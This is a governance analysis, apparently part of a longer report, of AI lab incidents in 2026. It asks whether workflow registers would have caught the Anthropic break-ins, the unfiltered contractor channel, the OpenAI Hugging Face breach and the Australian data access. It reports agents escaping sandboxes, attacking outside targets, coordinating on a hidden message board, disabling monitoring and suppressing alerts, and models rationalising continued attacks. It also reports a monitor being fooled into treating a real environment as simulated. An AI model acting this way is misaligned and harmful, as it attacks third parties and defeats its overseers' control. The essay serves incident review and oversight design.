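Anthropic's response to the discovery is better evidence for a register. It had to work out which runs could have let a model reach the internet, and it relied on AI agents to find them. Anthropic later disclosed that this search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling material for METR. They included a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found no other case as serious.

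All four incidents happened in exercises that Irregular had built. If every run had carried the identifier of a record listing its outside suppliers, Anthropic could have listed every run that used Irregular's exercises, including the January run, whatever anyone believed about its internet access. Staff would probably have found the break-in in July, though the register would not have stopped it.

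Irregular has also run tests with Meta and Google. A register at Anthropic could not have shown whether those tests had a similar fault. Only Irregular could check all of its customers' environments.

### Contractors' conversations without a filter

Anthropic disclosed in its August Risk Report that its classifiers for blocking help with biological weapons had not been blocking anything in traffic from contractors, who talk to its models and rate the answers. Developers use such ratings in post-training. The gap, which did not involve a break-in, reportedly lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and covered about 50,000 contractors. The Next Web put the total at 133 million chats.

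The missing filter does not show that any contractor asked for or received dangerous help. But an owner who recorded the filter as off would have had to give a reason. With a 90-day expiry, an approver would have considered that reason at least three times before April.

The owner might instead have assumed that the filter was on, as it was for customers, and copied that assumption into each renewal. Sending one test message that the filter should block would have shown whether it was on. This check would have been easier than the one at Irregular, because the contractors were presumably using Anthropic's own service, so no supplier would have had to cooperate.

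People may not have thought of this work as a sensitive workflow. The contractors were neither customers nor staff, so a policy for customers and another for internal use could both have left them out. Anthropic could have found the omission by sorting its usage logs by volume and checking which record covered each large block of traffic.

### Warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI used its own systems to run the test that led to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes a routine evaluation of how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could find and exploit security weaknesses. The research model, which only a few staff used, did most of the damage. With its product safeguards off, OpenAI relied on a sandbox to keep the agents off the internet.

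The agents got out and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI staff had already seen several warnings.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access | One team knew, but the leaders who handled the July alert did not understand the significance |
| 27 June | An alert, which responders traced to agents in this evaluation | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
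| 5 July | An alert, and signs that agents had taken over an internal software service | Staff took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses they knew about and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity | Staff stopped the evaluation and connected it to Hugging Face the next day |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes the alert of 27 June, which is the strongest evidence against the view that a register would have prevented the attack. The responders knew which evaluation was involved and roughly what the agents were doing, so they already had most of the information a register would have given them. A field for who may stop the work would have given them someone to call, but they did not think the run needed stopping.

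OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. The old rules were presumably not clear enough, but that doesn't prove they caused the decision, since the staff may have misjudged the risk.

The sighting in May was a different kind of failure, because the information never reached the people who needed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* begins with that sighting. Agents had first used the message board during training runs, so a note in the evaluation's own record would not have been enough. The research model was trained in the same period. If the evaluation's record had named the exact checkpoint and linked to its training record, the approver could have seen that agents had already communicated without permission and reached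 the internet during that training.

The restart on 7 July was probably the best chance to use this information. Staff knew that agents had taken over a service, and they had repaired it. An approver who could also see the May sighting and the June alert might have asked for monitoring first, or might have cut the sandboxes off from the service, as OpenAI did after the breach. Agents regained internet access the day after testing resumed.

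OpenAI already had chain-of-thought monitors but did not use them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is somewhat generous, because OpenAI had already improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

A record could have shown that this monitoring was off, but people might not have objected, because turning off product safeguards was part of the purpose of the test, and staff had tested the sandbox and trusted it. Still, an approver who saw product safeguards and monitoring both listed as off would have had good reason to ask what would happen if the sandbox failed. OpenAI later found that the rate at which a model attacked infrastructure during this evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software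 and instructions.

The clean-up also showed how hard it is to find every use of a model. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work that involved the research model's family. On 29 July they shut down one more checkpoint, which had been handling very little traffic. A register that lists the checkpoint used in each workflow is meant to prevent such omissions. But people are more likely to forget to register a rarely used checkpoint, so staff would still have had to search the access logs.

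Most of what is known about May and June comes from OpenAI itself. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days' work at OpenAI's offices, which focused mostly on 7 to 13 July. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how staff responded to the earlier signs.

### Who had to tell Australia

California's complaint against OpenAI alleges that in June 2026 the company's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. One of the sites was reportedly a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. A private lawsuit, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), also alleges unauthorised access to an Australian government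 healthcare database and cites a BBC report of 23 September.

OpenAI reportedly told the Australian government about the access in September, at least two months after it happened. OpenAI may have discovered the access late, in which case the main fault was in monitoring. If OpenAI knew by July, either somebody failed to report it or nobody had the job of reporting it.

Other cases suggest that discovery was at least part of the problem. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it linked its agents to the breach, and publicly disclosed its involvement the next day (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic notified Irregular and began contacting the three affected organisations three days after finding its incidents. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July, so it may have found the Australian access only during that review. This is an inference, and a company might well report a famous breach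 faster than one nobody has noticed.

The law might not have given anyone at OpenAI a deadline for telling Australia, since California's SB 53 covers only reports to California. The Next Web similarly notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal model that did most of the work in the Hugging Face breach.

The basic record described earlier would not have solved this. Its fields name who owns the work and who may stop it, but not who must inform outsiders harmed by it. Carlucci and colleagues found the same gap when they looked for the person who reports safety incidents to regulators. A record for any workflow that could reach outside systems should name someone responsible for informing those harmed, and the deadline should run from the first reasonable suspicion. This person could not have reported access that nobody had detected, but once it was detected, it would have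 been clear whose job it was to report it.

### California's allegations

California Attorney General Rob Bonta makes broader claims about how OpenAI manages its tests in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. He alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies, kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain its models, and ignored or missed signs of escape in the weeks before the attack. The state makes these allegations "on information and belief", meaning that it believes them to be true but has not yet proved them.

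According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta describing the attack as one of "80 known incidents". IBTimes UK notes that the figure comes from OpenAI's own reports and is not a count of separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some of the cases may have been minor.

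The state argues that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly through misleading statements about safety, and that its testing is a public nuisance. It wants court orders, repayment of any money acquired unlawfully, the surrender of profits, and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. An order to change how OpenAI runs its tests would matter much more than the penalties. These would total $400,000 if a court found 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, although it could count violations in other ways.

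In statements to the press, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals. According to The Vanguard USA, he also pointed to OpenAI's technical report, a separate independent report and the company's notices to affected organisations. No court had ruled on either claim when the state sued in mid-November, and none appears to have ruled since.

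The complaint and OpenAI's technical report disagree about how OpenAI learned of its loss of control. The complaint says that OpenAI claims to have learned of it only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In the report, OpenAI says that its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and that it informed Hugging Face the following day after the two companies compared evidence. Hugging Face had already publicly disclosed a breach on 16 July, without knowing that OpenAI's agents were behind it.

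Dated workflow records would help a court settle such questions. They could show who approved the restart on 7 July and what that person knew about the earlier warnings. But the state could also demand those records, which gives a developer a reason to keep them vague. A signed entry that reads "monitoring off" could look worse in court than no entry at all, unless the law required one.

### What a record would have caught

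The following judgements are inferences from the accounts above, and hindsight makes them look easier than they would have been at the time.

| Failure | Would a record have shown it? | Would anyone have acted? |
|---|---|---|
| Open internet access in Irregular's exercises | Only if somebody had tested the connection | Almost certainly |
| Runs missing from Anthropic's first search | Yes, if runs were linked to suppliers | Yes |
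| No biological filter on contractors' chats | Yes, if somebody had checked the live settings | Probably |
| No chain-of-thought monitoring of OpenAI's evaluation | Yes | Uncertain |
| Agents' activity on 27 June | Staff already knew about it | They decided not to stop the run |
| Unknown flaws in OpenAI's internal software service | No | Not applicable |
| Models attacking targets outside the exercise | No | Not applicable |

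A correct register entry can become false while the workflow is running. According to the complaint, as reported by the Associated Press, OpenAI discovered that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If an agent disabled monitoring, the register might still list it as on.

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. After a longer investigation, it concluded that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now describes two problems in the models' behaviour: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and recklessness in pursuing a narrow task.

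The researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in its transcript and changed the evidence it received. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but still took offensive actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A precise statement of purpose and permitted targets, copied from the record into the prompt, might therefore have restrained Opus 4.7, but it would have been less reliable with Mythos 5.

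An approver could not have learned this from Anthropic's pre-release tests, which had not indicated misbehaviour this severe, so the risk rating in a record would have been too low. Anthropic has since built a simulation of one of the exercises, in which Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

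Monitoring would not have fully solved the problem either. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads transcripts after a run, and it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. The company's live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. An approver who read only "monitor on" would not know which kind was running.

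The open connection is still just as important. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. One successful check would have protected outsiders even from a model willing to attack them.

OpenAI's case is harder, because the run might well have passed a check beforehand. The agents combined flaws that OpenAI did not know about in the internal software service, so no owner could have listed them. A register could have shown which sandboxes relied on that service and would fail together if it did. That might have persuaded someone to add another barrier, although every extra barrier takes time and money and the danger was still hypothetical.

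OpenAI could also have recorded in advance that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, or about 22%. Such tasks can lead a model to look for other ways to the answer, and they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. However, a test of advanced hacking needs some tasks that no model has solved, and a very hard task can look much the same as an impossible one until somebody solves it.

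These incidents are also a biased sample for judging how well registers work. They came to light because a victim noticed an attack or a developer searched its old transcripts. If an approver refused a dangerous run because its record looked wrong, there was no incident to investigate.
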